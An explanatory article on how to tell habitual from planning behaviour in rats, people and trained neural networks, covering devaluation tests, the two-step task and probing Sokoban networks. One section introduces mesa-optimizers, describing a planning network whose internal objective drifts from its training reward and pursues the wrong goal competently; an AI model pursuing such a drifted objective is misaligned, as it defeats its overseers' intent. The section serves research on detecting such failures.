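# When learned agents plan instead of acting from habit, and how to detect the switch

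## Habit, planning and search in learning agents

In psychology and computer science, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and can learn from the results, such as a rat, a person or a game-playing program. An agent can choose an action by habit, repeating what worked before in the same situation, or by planning, working out where each option would lead and taking the most promising one. Habit is faster, but planning copes better with change. Animals and people appear to use both, and neuroscientists have studied for decades when each takes over. Researchers have begun to ask the same question about artificial neural networks, which are programs that get their behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules.

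*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) compares two idealised rats in a maze with a short, a medium and a long path to food. The maze comes from the psychologist Edward Tolman, who held that rats learn maps. One rat has a map. The other has only a record, built up over many runs, of how good each path has been. While every path is open, both take the short one. If a boulder blocks only the short path, both run into it, return to the start and take the medium path, the first because its map shows that the path is clear, the second because the path is next best on its record. They behave differently only when the boulder blocks both the short and medium paths. After hitting it, the rat with the map goes straight to the long path, while the other tries the medium path and hits the boulder again.

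So in two of the three cases, an observer cannot tell habit from planning by watching the rats' choices. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026), a paper on simulating everyday human behaviour, makes the same point about people: a single action can come from habit, goal-directed control or both at once, so its source is hard to infer from behaviour alone.

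### States, values and models

Reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning from reward, lets us describe both rats in the same terms. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains these terms using a foraging bird. The state is the bird's situation, such as which field it is over. An action is what it does next, and the reward is a number for what it gets, high for worms and low for a wasted flight. The policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the bird can expect from then on if it follows its policy, with later rewards usually counting for less.

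Model-free control means choosing by stored values or action tendencies, without predicting what will follow. The rat with the record works this way. Researchers call its stored values "cached", and one standard rule for updating them, Q-learning, is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward received, and $s'$ is the next state. The bracketed term is the prediction error, the amount by which the result exceeded or fell short of the stored value. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that error is added to the stored value, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The agent can learn that an action has become worse only by taking it.

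Model-based control means choosing by predicting the consequences of actions and valuing them at the time of choice. Its simplest form is a look-ahead of one step:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The new term, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, is the agent's model, which estimates how likely action $a$ is to lead from $s$ to $s'$. The agent weights the value $V(s')$ of each possible next state by that probability and adds the immediate reward $r(s,a)$.

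Suppose both rats start with values of 10, 8 and 6 for the short, medium and long paths, a learning rate of one half and no discounting. A boulder now blocks the short and medium paths, so a trip down either earns 0. The model-free rat tries the short path, and its stored value for that path drops from 10 to 5. The medium path now has the highest value, 8, so the rat tries it next, and that value drops to 4. The long path, at 6, is then the highest, and the rat takes it on the third trip. The rat with a model also earns nothing on its first trip, but it learns from that trip that the boulder blocks both paths. Its look-ahead sums for both fall to 0, and it takes the long path on the second trip.

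Looking one step ahead is seldom enough, but looking further quickly takes much more computation, since four possible moves at each of ten steps give more than a million sequences. Jensen explains that the usual compromise is to look a few steps ahead and use cached values for the rest, and some researchers have proposed that people do this too. A single decision can therefore combine model-based and model-free control. Dolan and Dayan treat them as two ends of a spectrum, with other methods in between.

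### Habit and model-free learning

A habit is an action that a situation triggers because of past repetition or reward, regardless of what its outcome is now worth. A goal-directed action is one that the agent chooses because it expects the action to bring an outcome it currently values. Many neuroscientists map habits onto model-free control and goal-directed actions onto model-based control, and often use the terms interchangeably. The mapping makes some sense, since the cached values used in model-free control don't change until the agent has new experience. But *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects that model-free learning depends entirely on the worth of past outcomes, which isn't supposed to affect a habit.

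*Habits without Values*, by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, models habits as growing from repetition alone. Each time the agent takes an action in a situation, the link between the two gets stronger, whether or not the action is rewarded. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, illustrates this with a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the odds reverse after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the agent soon rates B higher, but the habit part keeps favouring A long after the reversal, until the agent has been choosing B consistently. An ordinary model-free learner would have lowered its estimate of A's value once the rewards stopped, so on this view model-free learning belongs with goal-directed control, as a second way of tracking value.

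Two recent studies support the idea of a learning process that ignores reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound. A dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracked the animals' movements. It shrank as a sound came to predict the movement, grew again when an unfamiliar noise replaced the sound, and showed no significant response to rewards larger or smaller than expected.

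*A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets covering 594 human participants. In most of the datasets, participants had to learn which of three responses went with each of two to six stimuli. The more often a model-free learner has made a mistake, the more strongly it should avoid it. People avoided their past mistakes when there were few stimuli, but mostly did not when there were six. The best-fitting account combined a fast, limited working memory with a slow process that strengthens whatever response a person makes, right or wrong. The tasks involve no sequences of moves, so they don't show how much cached values matter in longer problems, but the results do show that a mixture of memory and repetition can easily be mistaken for model-free learning.

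For an artificial network, "model-free" describes a computation, while "habit" describes a relation between an action and its outcome. Evidence that a network predicts nothing before it acts therefore does not establish whether its behaviour would change if the outcome lost its value, which outcome devaluation tests.

### Plans, planning and search

Planning can also mean either representing a plan or searching among several. Much of the evidence about planning in networks comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, give testable definitions. A plan is a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model can predict the network's future actions from its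 current internal state, and if changing that state changes the plan accordingly. Search is a decision process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. They do not require the predictions to come from an explicit model of the world.

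The definitions set increasingly strict conditions for having a plan, planning and searching. A dancer who has learned a routine by heart has a plan but need not be planning, because performing from memory requires no evaluation. A walker who has one route in mind, foresees that a bridge will be closed and changes that part of the route is planning by revising a single plan. A chess program that compares thousands of continuations and plays the best one is searching. The difference between revising one plan and searching matters in practice because researchers can find strong evidence of a plan and still disagree about whether a network searches, as these two teams do over closely related Sokoban networks.

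### How an agent learned and how it acts

The term "model-free" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either how engineers trained an agent or how the agent computes when it acts. MuZero, a game-playing program, is model-based in both senses, because it learns an explicit model of its game and searches through it before each move. An agent built on Dyna, an architecture from 1991, is model-free only in the second sense. It uses a learned model offline to practise on imagined experience, then acts from cached values without looking ahead.

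Model-free training can also produce behaviour that looks model-based. Jensen describes work by Wang and colleagues, who used model-free methods to train a recurrent network, one that carries information forward from step to step, on many related tasks. After training, with its connections fixed, the network could adapt to a new task within a single episode. It also behaved in a "model-based" way on the two-step task, a standard laboratory test for distinguishing model-based from model-free control. This shows that the name of a training method is poor evidence about what the trained network computes, although it does not prove that the network was planning.

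A network trained without a model can still come to contain one. Model-free training means only that nobody built a model in and that the training procedure doesn't use one. The training adjusts the network towards whatever earns reward. In a puzzle like Sokoban, where the layout changes with every level and some mistakes are final, predicting the effect of a push earns more reward than memorising a response to each position. Given enough capacity and enough steps of computation per move, training can produce the machinery for such predictions as a by-product. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found parts of it in a Sokoban network: connections that encode how each move changes a position, and negative signals where a wall blocks a move.

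### Three senses of "switch"

A switch is a change in the extent to which planning determines behaviour. It can be gradual, and writers use the word for changes on different timescales.

On the shortest timescale, animals switch between planning and habit from one moment to the next. Rats at a junction sometimes stop and look back and forth, and recordings from the hippocampus, a brain region that maps places, show activity sweeping ahead of the rat's position along the possible paths. A few steps later the rat is running again without pausing. People also make slips of action, in which a familiar cue triggers an old response that no longer serves their goal.

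A change in the kind of situation can also trigger a switch. Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues in which people chose between heavily practised options, worked through a three-step decision tree, or chose between a practised option and the tree. When people worked through the tree, activity in the caudate nucleus tracked the values of upcoming branches. Activity in the putamen, a neighbouring region, tracked only the values of the practised options. When the two kinds of option competed, both signals were present, even for options the person then rejected. This makes a switch harder to detect, because a brain or a network may compute a plan and then act on something else. A switch requires a change in arbitration, the process that determines whether habit or planning controls the next action.

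The slowest switch happens over the course of learning. Rats pause and look around less as they come to know a maze, which early researchers read as a move from searching a map to something more automatic. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the mouse study, compares the change to buying lunch. A customer deliberates over the sandwiches on a first visit and picks the usual one by default after many visits. The mouse experiments do not establish that the animals planned at first, because the system they used early in learning learns from reward prediction errors, as model-free methods do. The mice could therefore have shifted from that system to pure repetition without planning before or after the shift.

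In animals, the classic switch is from planning to habit. A network starts with random connections and cannot yet plan, so the interesting change is when it begins to plan, which happened early in training in the Sokoban network. The first two senses concern a network whose connections stay fixed. Studying the third means comparing copies of the network saved at different points in training.

### Reading and editing a network's activity

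*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a network's weights as the numbers set by training and its activity as the values it computes while processing an input. The weights stay the same from one move to the next unless training continues. The activity changes with every input, and in a recurrent network it also carries over from earlier steps, so it is the place to look for a plan that the network forms while acting. Researchers can record every value, copy the network exactly and rerun it from the same point, which gives them an advantage over those who study brains.

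A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a specified fact from a network's activity. For each possible answer, it multiplies each activity value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, then picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square of a Sokoban board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes had to be simple because a powerful classifier might solve the puzzle itself, even if the network had not. As a check, the researchers trained identical probes on the raw picture of the board, and these did far worse, which suggests that the network had worked the information out. However, an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

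To find out whether it does, researchers use causal intervention, editing the activity and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Schulz and Scheuber liken this to an experimental lesion in an animal, though an edit can be far more specific. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, for instance, make the smallest change to the activity that pushes a probe's score for "up" past a chosen level, then count how often the agent acts accordingly. One of their probes predicted the agent's own movements fairly well, yet editing along it redirected the agent in only about 7% of cases on average. A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the push may have been too weak to have any effect or so strong that the agent behaved at random. An edit to one square can also leave the rest of the activity contradicting it.

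### Why a change in computation might matter for safety

A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019. The training process is also an optimizer, and the objective of the mesa-optimizer it produces may differ from the reward used in training.

In an unfamiliar situation, a network that acts from habit will mostly do what it learned to do in the nearest familiar one. This can go badly wrong, but the network can't work out a new way to reach a bad outcome. A network that plans can assemble sequences of actions that nobody saw during training, and if its objective has drifted from the intended one, it can pursue the wrong goal competently. This is why Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues hope that understanding how networks plan and represent objectives will help people detect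 or correct such failures. It is less clear whether the onset of planning is itself a useful warning, since a plan can serve a harmless objective. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that a Sokoban network of about 1.3 million parameters already counts as a mesa-optimizer, and that its internal values differ from the training reward only in benign ways.

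## Outcome devaluation as a test for habit

Outcome devaluation distinguishes habit from goal-directed action by changing what the outcome is worth, whereas placing the boulder in the maze distinguished two rats by changing where the paths led. An experimenter trains an animal to work for a food, makes that food worthless to the animal, then checks whether it still works for it. A goal-directed animal should slow down at once, while an animal acting from habit should carry on.

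### Training, devaluation and test

In the classic version, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenter then removes the lever and devalues the pellets, either by letting the rat eat some and then injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or by feeding it as many pellets as it wants just before the test. The lever has to be absent because a rat that pressed it and then felt sick could learn to avoid it without knowing what it produces.

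Next the lever returns, but pressing it delivers nothing, in what psychologists call an extinction test. Any rat presses less when no food arrives, so the experimenter compares the rats that were given an aversion to the pellets with controls that had the same training and still like them. Finally, pressing earns pellets again. If the averse rats now press less than the controls, the aversion took hold, so any failure to press less during the extinction test was not because they still liked the food.

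The choice of control group also matters, because nausea might make a rat sluggish whatever it knows about the lever. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) gave every rat two foods, one earned by pressing and one free. They then made half the rats averse to the earned food and the other half equally averse to the free food. The rats averse to the earned food pressed less in the extinction test. Both groups had gone through the same sickness, so the difference must have come from knowing which food the lever produced. These rats had little training. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, they had earned 50 pellets with every press rewarded and another 50 with about one press in nine rewarded.

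### Why the test gives no feedback

Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and 0 after devaluation, every press in training yields one pellet, and nothing that happens afterwards matters. After enough training, the cached value of pressing is 10. The look-ahead value is also 10, the probability of a pellet (1) times its worth (10). Devaluation immediately changes the look-ahead value to 1 × 0 = 0. The cached value stays at 10 because Q-learning updates it only when the rat presses.

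The table adds what happens after the first press of the test, with a learning rate of one half.

| | Pellets still good | Pellets devalued |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead value at the start of the test | 10 | 0 |
| Cached value at the start of the test | 10 | 10 |
| Cached value after one press, no pellet delivered | 5 | 5 |
| Cached value after one press, pellet delivered | 10 | 5 |

When pressing produces no pellets, its cached value falls equally in the devalued and control groups, so purely model-free rats behave the same in both. If pressing did produce pellets, the devalued rats would learn from them that pressing is no longer worthwhile. The groups would then differ after a single press, and the experimenter would mistake this learning for planning.

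Real rats show the same pattern. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as controls when pressing produced no pellets, but clearly less once it did. Testing them only while pressing produced pellets would have made them look goal-directed.

### Extended training in rats

In 1980 Adams found that rats went on pressing for devalued pellets after five days of training. Two years later he tested whether the amount of training was responsible. As Nelson describes the experiment, rats earned either 100 or 500 pellets, one for every press. In the extinction test, rats whose pellets had been devalued pressed significantly less than controls if they had earned 100 pellets, but about as much as controls if they had earned 500. Once the pellets returned, the devalued rats in both groups pressed less, so the aversion had worked in both.

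The 500-pellet rats had both pressed more and eaten more, so Adams ran further experiments to separate the two. In one, rats pressed about as often as the 500-pellet group but earned only 100 pellets. Rats trained this way over two days still slowed down after devaluation, while rats trained over ten days did not. In another, one group ate most of its pellets free over nine sessions, with the levers withdrawn. This group did not slow down after devaluation, although it had pressed no more in total than a group that did. Repeated pressing therefore could not have been the whole cause, and the spacing of training and the rats' exposure to the food also mattered.

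The reward schedule also matters. On a ratio schedule, the number of pellets depends on the number of presses, so a rat that presses faster gets more. On an interval schedule, a press produces a pellet only after some time has passed, so pressing faster gains little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) trained rats on one schedule or the other for two sessions of 30 pellets each. After devaluation, only the rats on ratio schedules slowed down, even when the experimenters matched the chance that a press would produce a pellet or the time between pellets. So a rat can become insensitive to devaluation after modest training if its rate of pressing has little effect on how many pellets it gets.

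One theory attributes the effect of extended training to the uncertainty of each system's estimates, but any theory has to allow for exceptions. Colwill and Rescorla (1985) gave rats moderate training on one response and extensive training on another, both for the same reward, and devaluation reduced both responses equally. In 1988 they found that overtraining made rats more sensitive to devaluation. Nelson cites a suggestion by Dickinson and colleagues that animals stay goal-directed when they work with several responses and rewards, because this keeps the relation between each response and its reward noticeable.

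The result can depend on which action the experimenter measures, even within one animal. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021), mice with long training kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but their licking and checks for food still depended on the reward's value. The label "habit" therefore applies to an action, and an animal can combine habits with goal-directed actions in the same task.

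### Breaking the link between action and outcome

A goal-directed agent must want the outcome and know that its action produces it. Devaluation makes the agent stop wanting the outcome, while a companion test, contingency degradation, breaks the link between action and outcome. In the mild version, food starts to arrive just as often whether or not the rat presses the lever. In a harsher version, the omission schedule, pressing delays the food.

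Dickinson, Squire and colleagues (1998) trained rats on two levers until they had earned either 120 or 360 pellets from each. They then introduced free sucrose, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. Both levers still delivered pellets. Rats in the 120-pellet group cut back on the lever that delayed the sucrose, while rats in the 360-pellet group pressed both levers at similar rates.

This agrees with the devaluation results, but the omission test is harder to interpret because the rats experience the consequences of pressing throughout. Even a model-free learner would eventually adjust, so the test partly measures how fast an animal learns. It has not solved the problem of detecting habits in people either, as indicated by the title of a 2025 paper by Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*.

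### What brain damage changes

Damage to two neighbouring parts of the rat prefrontal cortex has opposite effects on the devaluation test. Killcross and Coutureau (2003) damaged one or the other before training. Rats with prelimbic damage kept working for devalued food even after brief training, while rats with infralimbic damage slowed down even after extended training.

The striatum divides in a similar way. Rats with damage to its dorsomedial part respond as if from habit even early in training, whereas damage to the dorsolateral part keeps them goal-directed. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) gave rats with dorsolateral damage and rats that had undergone sham surgery the same long training on an interval schedule. The sham group became insensitive to devaluation, but the rats with dorsolateral damage pressed less for the devalued food.

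Damage to one brain region makes lever pressing rigid early, and damage to another prevents the rigidity. This would be hard to explain if a single system controlled the press and merely grew rigid with practice. The evidence for early rigidity is the weaker of the two. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that an animal that ignores devaluation after brain damage may not be acting from habit. It may instead have trouble recalling the outcome or using what it recalls. Dolan and Dayan report that prelimbic damage disrupts goal-directed action only when it precedes training, which suggests that the region helps an animal learn such actions but isn't needed to perform them later.

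Damage that restores sensitivity to devaluation is better evidence for a separate habit system, since a general impairment is unlikely to help a rat adjust to its food's new value. Coutureau and Killcross restored sensitivity in overtrained rats by temporarily inactivating the infralimbic cortex after training. The rats must still have known what the lever produced, and the intact infralimbic cortex had somehow kept that knowledge from guiding their behavior. Balleine and Dezfouli offer another explanation for some of these results. Habits are fast, so an animal may complete a habitual action before goal-directed control has had time to act, and disabling the habit gives that control more time.

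### Overtraining in people

Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that extended training makes people insensitive to devaluation too. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, with an abstract image showing which snack was available. One group of 16 trained for a day and another of 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and took a test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

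In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), De Wit, Kindt and colleagues ran five experiments that tried to produce stronger habits through longer training. In the first two, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid an unpleasant shock or noise, and the experimenters then disconnected one electrode or removed one earpiece. In the third, participants earned coins, some of which later cost them points. The last two closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, but outside a scanner.

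| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| Avoiding a noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | 1,897 or 8,642 presses on average | 3.96 |
| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 2,105 or 11,407 presses on average | 3.71 |

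The Bayes factor compares how well two models explain the data. A value above 1 favours the model in which the amount of training does not affect people's sensitivity to devaluation, and a value near 4 is moderate evidence for it. The result of the noise experiment slightly favours the model in which training does have an effect, but the pattern does not support habits, because the people with the most training were no less sensitive than those with the least. In the shock experiment, participants cut their responses by 74% on average for the disconnected electrode and by only 2% for the live one.

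A small difference in instructions might explain the conflict with the original study. Participants learned at the start that they could stop pressing for a snack they no longer wanted. Tricomi's one-day group heard this on the day of the test, and the three-day group had heard it two days earlier. De Wit and colleagues repeated it every day. The original three-day group may have kept pressing partly because they remembered the instruction less well. The noise and stress of the scanner may also have weakened their goal-directed control.

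Later evidence has weakened the scanner explanation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two later replications, one by Pool and colleagues at several sites and one by Gera and colleagues inside a scanner. Neither found an effect of longer training, but both teams found that most participants in both groups had failed to adjust to the devaluation. They argued that a single day of training had already been enough to form habits, so more training could not add anything.

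Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tested this idea with 107 people, using money in place of food. Pressing earned diamonds or gold bars, both worth money, until a message announced that one of them would now reduce the participant's pay. Overtraining again produced no more habit-like responding. This time 71 people clearly adjusted to the change, including a larger share of the overtrained group (40 of 52) than of the briefly trained group (31 of 55). If one day were enough to give most people a habit, far fewer should have adjusted. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019), which compared training periods that differed fivefold, and *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) also found no effect of the amount of training in people.

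People presumably do form habits, but laboratory training may be too short to produce them. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new everyday habit took 66 days on average to form. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) adds that laboratories crowd the training together and lack the familiar surroundings that trigger habits in daily life.

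People may also form habits in the laboratory but suppress them. In a task that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe, participants responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but the same participants showed goal-directed control when they had longer to prepare. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports an effect of overtraining that appears in fast responses. A devaluation test without time pressure could miss such habits.

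### When persistence does not mean habit

The worked example shows how a planner can fail the test. If a rat has forgotten which food the lever produces and expects one that is still worth 10, its look-ahead value stays at 10 and it keeps pressing. A rat will also keep pressing if devaluation lowers the worth of a pellet only from 10 to 8 and nothing else in the cage is worth more than 2. Both rats choose by predicted outcomes but appear to act from habit. A subject that responds to every cue alike because of a drug, an injury or distraction also appears to act from habit.

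Weak devaluation is a problem in the human experiments. People who are full of M&Ms know that nobody will make them eat the ones they earn, so they may keep pressing to collect them for later, or because they are bored. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found that the participants who adjusted their behaviour least tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant than others did. The correlation between the strength of the devaluation and the change in behaviour was 0.32 in their own data, and 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation accounts for only some of the differences between people, but it accounts for enough that labelling any one person "habitual" is unsafe.

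Poor knowledge of outcomes matters most in psychiatry, where researchers have interpreted insensitivity to devaluation as a sign of excessive habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a study of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder whose failures on a devaluation test were associated with poor knowledge of which response led to which outcome, but not with their knowledge of which response matched which cue. They also cite studies that compared devaluation tests with the two-step task. People who scored higher on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, but model-free scores were unrelated to adjustment. Devaluation tests therefore appear to measure the strength of goal-directed control much better than the strength of habit.

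The test also has a statistical weakness. Balleine and Dezfouli note that researchers infer a habit when they find no difference between devalued and control groups, and a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real difference.

A devaluation test gives stronger evidence when the agent slows down than when it carries on. An agent that slows down without feedback must be using some knowledge of the outcome, although certain agents can do this without search. If the agent carries on, the test shows only that such knowledge did not control its behaviour. Before calling the behaviour a habit, an experimenter needs to check that each subject really stopped wanting the outcome, knows which action produces which outcome, and still responds selectively to cues. The same checks apply to a trained network, which must also have some way of detecting that the outcome has changed.

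### Habits from repetition

Passing all these checks would still leave open what kind of habit the test had found. A cached value of 10 would explain why an overtrained rat keeps pressing, but so would the repetition account of Miller and colleagues. The idea is old. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) traces it to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose law of exercise held that people tend to repeat earlier actions regardless of reward. A simple rule of this kind gives each action in a situation a habit strength $H$ between 0 and 1, and after every choice updates the action taken by

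$$H \leftarrow H + \alpha\,(1 - H)$$

while the strengths of the alternatives shrink by the same fraction $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, an action that starts at 0 reaches about 0.65 after ten repetitions in a row.

The cached-value and repetition accounts of habit both predict that an overtrained animal will ignore devaluation in an extinction test, so the classic experiment cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when people repeat one action more often than another without gaining more by it. Only the repetition account then predicts a bias towards the more frequent action, because the cached values of the two actions should be equal. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* describes two tasks that varied how often participants made a response independently of its value. More frequent choices during training led to stronger habits at test, and habit strength was largely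 unrelated to value-based measures of habit.

The two accounts also make different predictions about what happens once the rat receives the devalued food. A cached value falls with each devalued pellet, so a model-free rat should stop pressing without any help from planning. Under the repetition rule, every further press strengthens the habit, and the rat stops only if goal-directed control overrides it. Balleine and Dezfouli report that overtrained rats with intact brains stop about as quickly as moderately trained ones when they receive the devalued food. After damage to the network that supports goal-directed control, however, animals tend to keep performing an action even when it earns food they will not eat. This result favours the repetition rule, because a cached value should have fallen despite the damage.

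The older rat experiments are harder for the repetition account to explain. Some of Adams's rats made as many presses in two days as others made in ten, and only the ten-day group became insensitive to devaluation. The rats that got most of their pellets free also became insensitive, without any extra pressing. The number of repetitions alone cannot explain either result. A repetition account would have to add that each repetition counts for more when training is spaced, and that free food weakens goal-directed control because the rat learns that pellets arrive whether it presses or not.

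## Behaviour that looks like planning without search

Several strategies pass the devaluation test without search. Most also pass the two-step task, the standard test for distinguishing model-based from model-free control.

### The two-step task

A devaluation experiment changes the value of an outcome once, whereas the task that Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* changes it continually. On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, while B does the opposite. Researchers call the frequent transitions "common" and the others "rare". Each screen offers two further options, and the chosen one either pays money or pays nothing. The chances of payment drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so there is always something to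 learn. The experimenters told participants that the transition probabilities would stay the same, and they did.

Suppose a person picks A, reaches the blue screen through a rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits A with the win and becomes more likely to pick it again. A planner credits the blue option and becomes more likely to pick B, because B is more likely to lead back to blue.

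To put numbers on this, let every value start at 0.5, with a learning rate of one half. The win raises the blue option to 0.75. A planner that expects to take the best option on each screen then calculates

$$Q_{MB}(A) = 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.75 = 0.575$$

$$Q_{MB}(B) = 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0.675$$

The simplest model-free learner raises its stored value for A straight to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. The two controllers disagree whenever the transition was rare:

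| Last trial | Model-free learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to repeat |
| Common transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | Tends to repeat | Tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Tends to switch | Tends to repeat |

To allow for people who do some of each, Daw and colleagues fitted a weighted mixture. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, write it as

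$$Q = w\,Q_{MB} + (1 - w)\,Q_{MF}$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for a pure planner and 0 for a pure model-free learner. A further rule turns the mixed values into probabilities, so that people usually but not always pick the symbol with the higher value.

Each of the 17 participants made 201 pairs of choices. A reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as a model-free learner would, but the effect was smaller after a rare transition, as expected from planning. The median $w$ was 0.39, which gives A a value of 0.68 and B a value of 0.57 in the worked example. The typical participant would therefore lean towards repeating A, and only someone with a $w$ above about 0.71 would lean towards B. Individually, 14 of the 17 participants showed the sign of model-free learning and 10 showed the sign of planning.

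Daw and colleagues also scanned the same participants' brains. They found that prediction errors in the ventral striatum, which the standard theory attributes to a purely model-free system, also reflected model-based predictions. This effect was stronger in people whose choices were more model-based. So even if behaviour mixes the two strategies, it may not come from two separate controllers that compete just before each choice.

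### Planners that look like mixtures

A $w$ of 0.39 could come from planners who misunderstand the task, as well as from people who plan less than half the time or give planning less than half the weight in their choices. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare gave people more detailed instructions, and their choices became mainly model-based, with little or no simple model-free influence. They also simulated pure planners with mistaken beliefs about the task, for instance that the first symbol itself affects the chance of a reward, and the usual analysis classed these planners as mixtures of model-based and model-free. Many real participants also misunderstood the task.

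Fixed action sequences can distort the result in the same direction. Balleine and Dezfouli describe a version of the task in which each first choice leads to one of two slot machines, each with a left and a right arm. A person who has just won by choosing A and then pulling the left arm might repeat both actions as a single sequence. If the win followed a rare transition, repeating A looks model-free even if the person chose the sequence by planning.

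The second choice can reveal that a person is carrying out a learned sequence of actions. After a win, people who repeated their first choice also tended to pull the same arm again, even when they had landed at the other machine. They did not do this when they had changed their first choice, so they were not treating the two machines alike. They were also faster when completing a sequence (under 379 milliseconds) than when breaking one off (over 437 milliseconds). A mixture of model-based and model-free control reproduced the first choices as well as a model with sequences did, but only the model with sequences reproduced both choices. Rats came to behave similarly after long training. The sequence account probably applies less to the original task, because the options swapped sides at random and a fixed pair of movements would often have picked the wrong option.

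The mixture, which puts a single weight between two textbook controllers, also describes the data poorly. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, compared models on a two-step dataset of 548 people. The purely model-free model scored 257.9 and the mixture 255.2 (lower is better). Models that a language model wrote and refined automatically scored about 221.

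This doesn't undermine the finding that people use the transition structure, but it does mean that a low $w$ is poor evidence of habit, and that a change in $w$ can reflect a change in how well someone understands the task. The imitators described next cause the opposite error by making an agent without search look like a planner.

### The successor representation

A successor representation is a stored prediction of which states the agent will visit later if it goes on acting as it does now. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits the idea to Peter Dayan. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the agent stores a number $M(s,a,s')$, the expected number of future visits to $s'$, with later visits usually counting for less. It stores the reward $R(s')$ of each state separately, and values an action by multiplying and adding:

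$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

Nothing in this calculation traces a route. The agent did that work earlier, through experience, and stored only the totals.

An agent stands at the entrance of a building and can go left or right. The left room leads to a kitchen with 10 units of food, and the right room leads to a cellar with 2. Without discounting, the stored prediction for going left is one visit to the left room and one to the kitchen, and the prediction for going right is one visit to the right room and one to the cellar. Going left is therefore worth 10 and going right is worth 2.

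Now someone swaps the food. The agent discovers the swap by starting in each side room and walking on from there, without passing through the entrance. Back at the entrance, it multiplies its old predictions by the new rewards and gets 2 for left and 10 for right, so it goes right at once. An agent with cached values still has 10 for left and 2 for right, because it has not gone left or right from the entrance since the swap.

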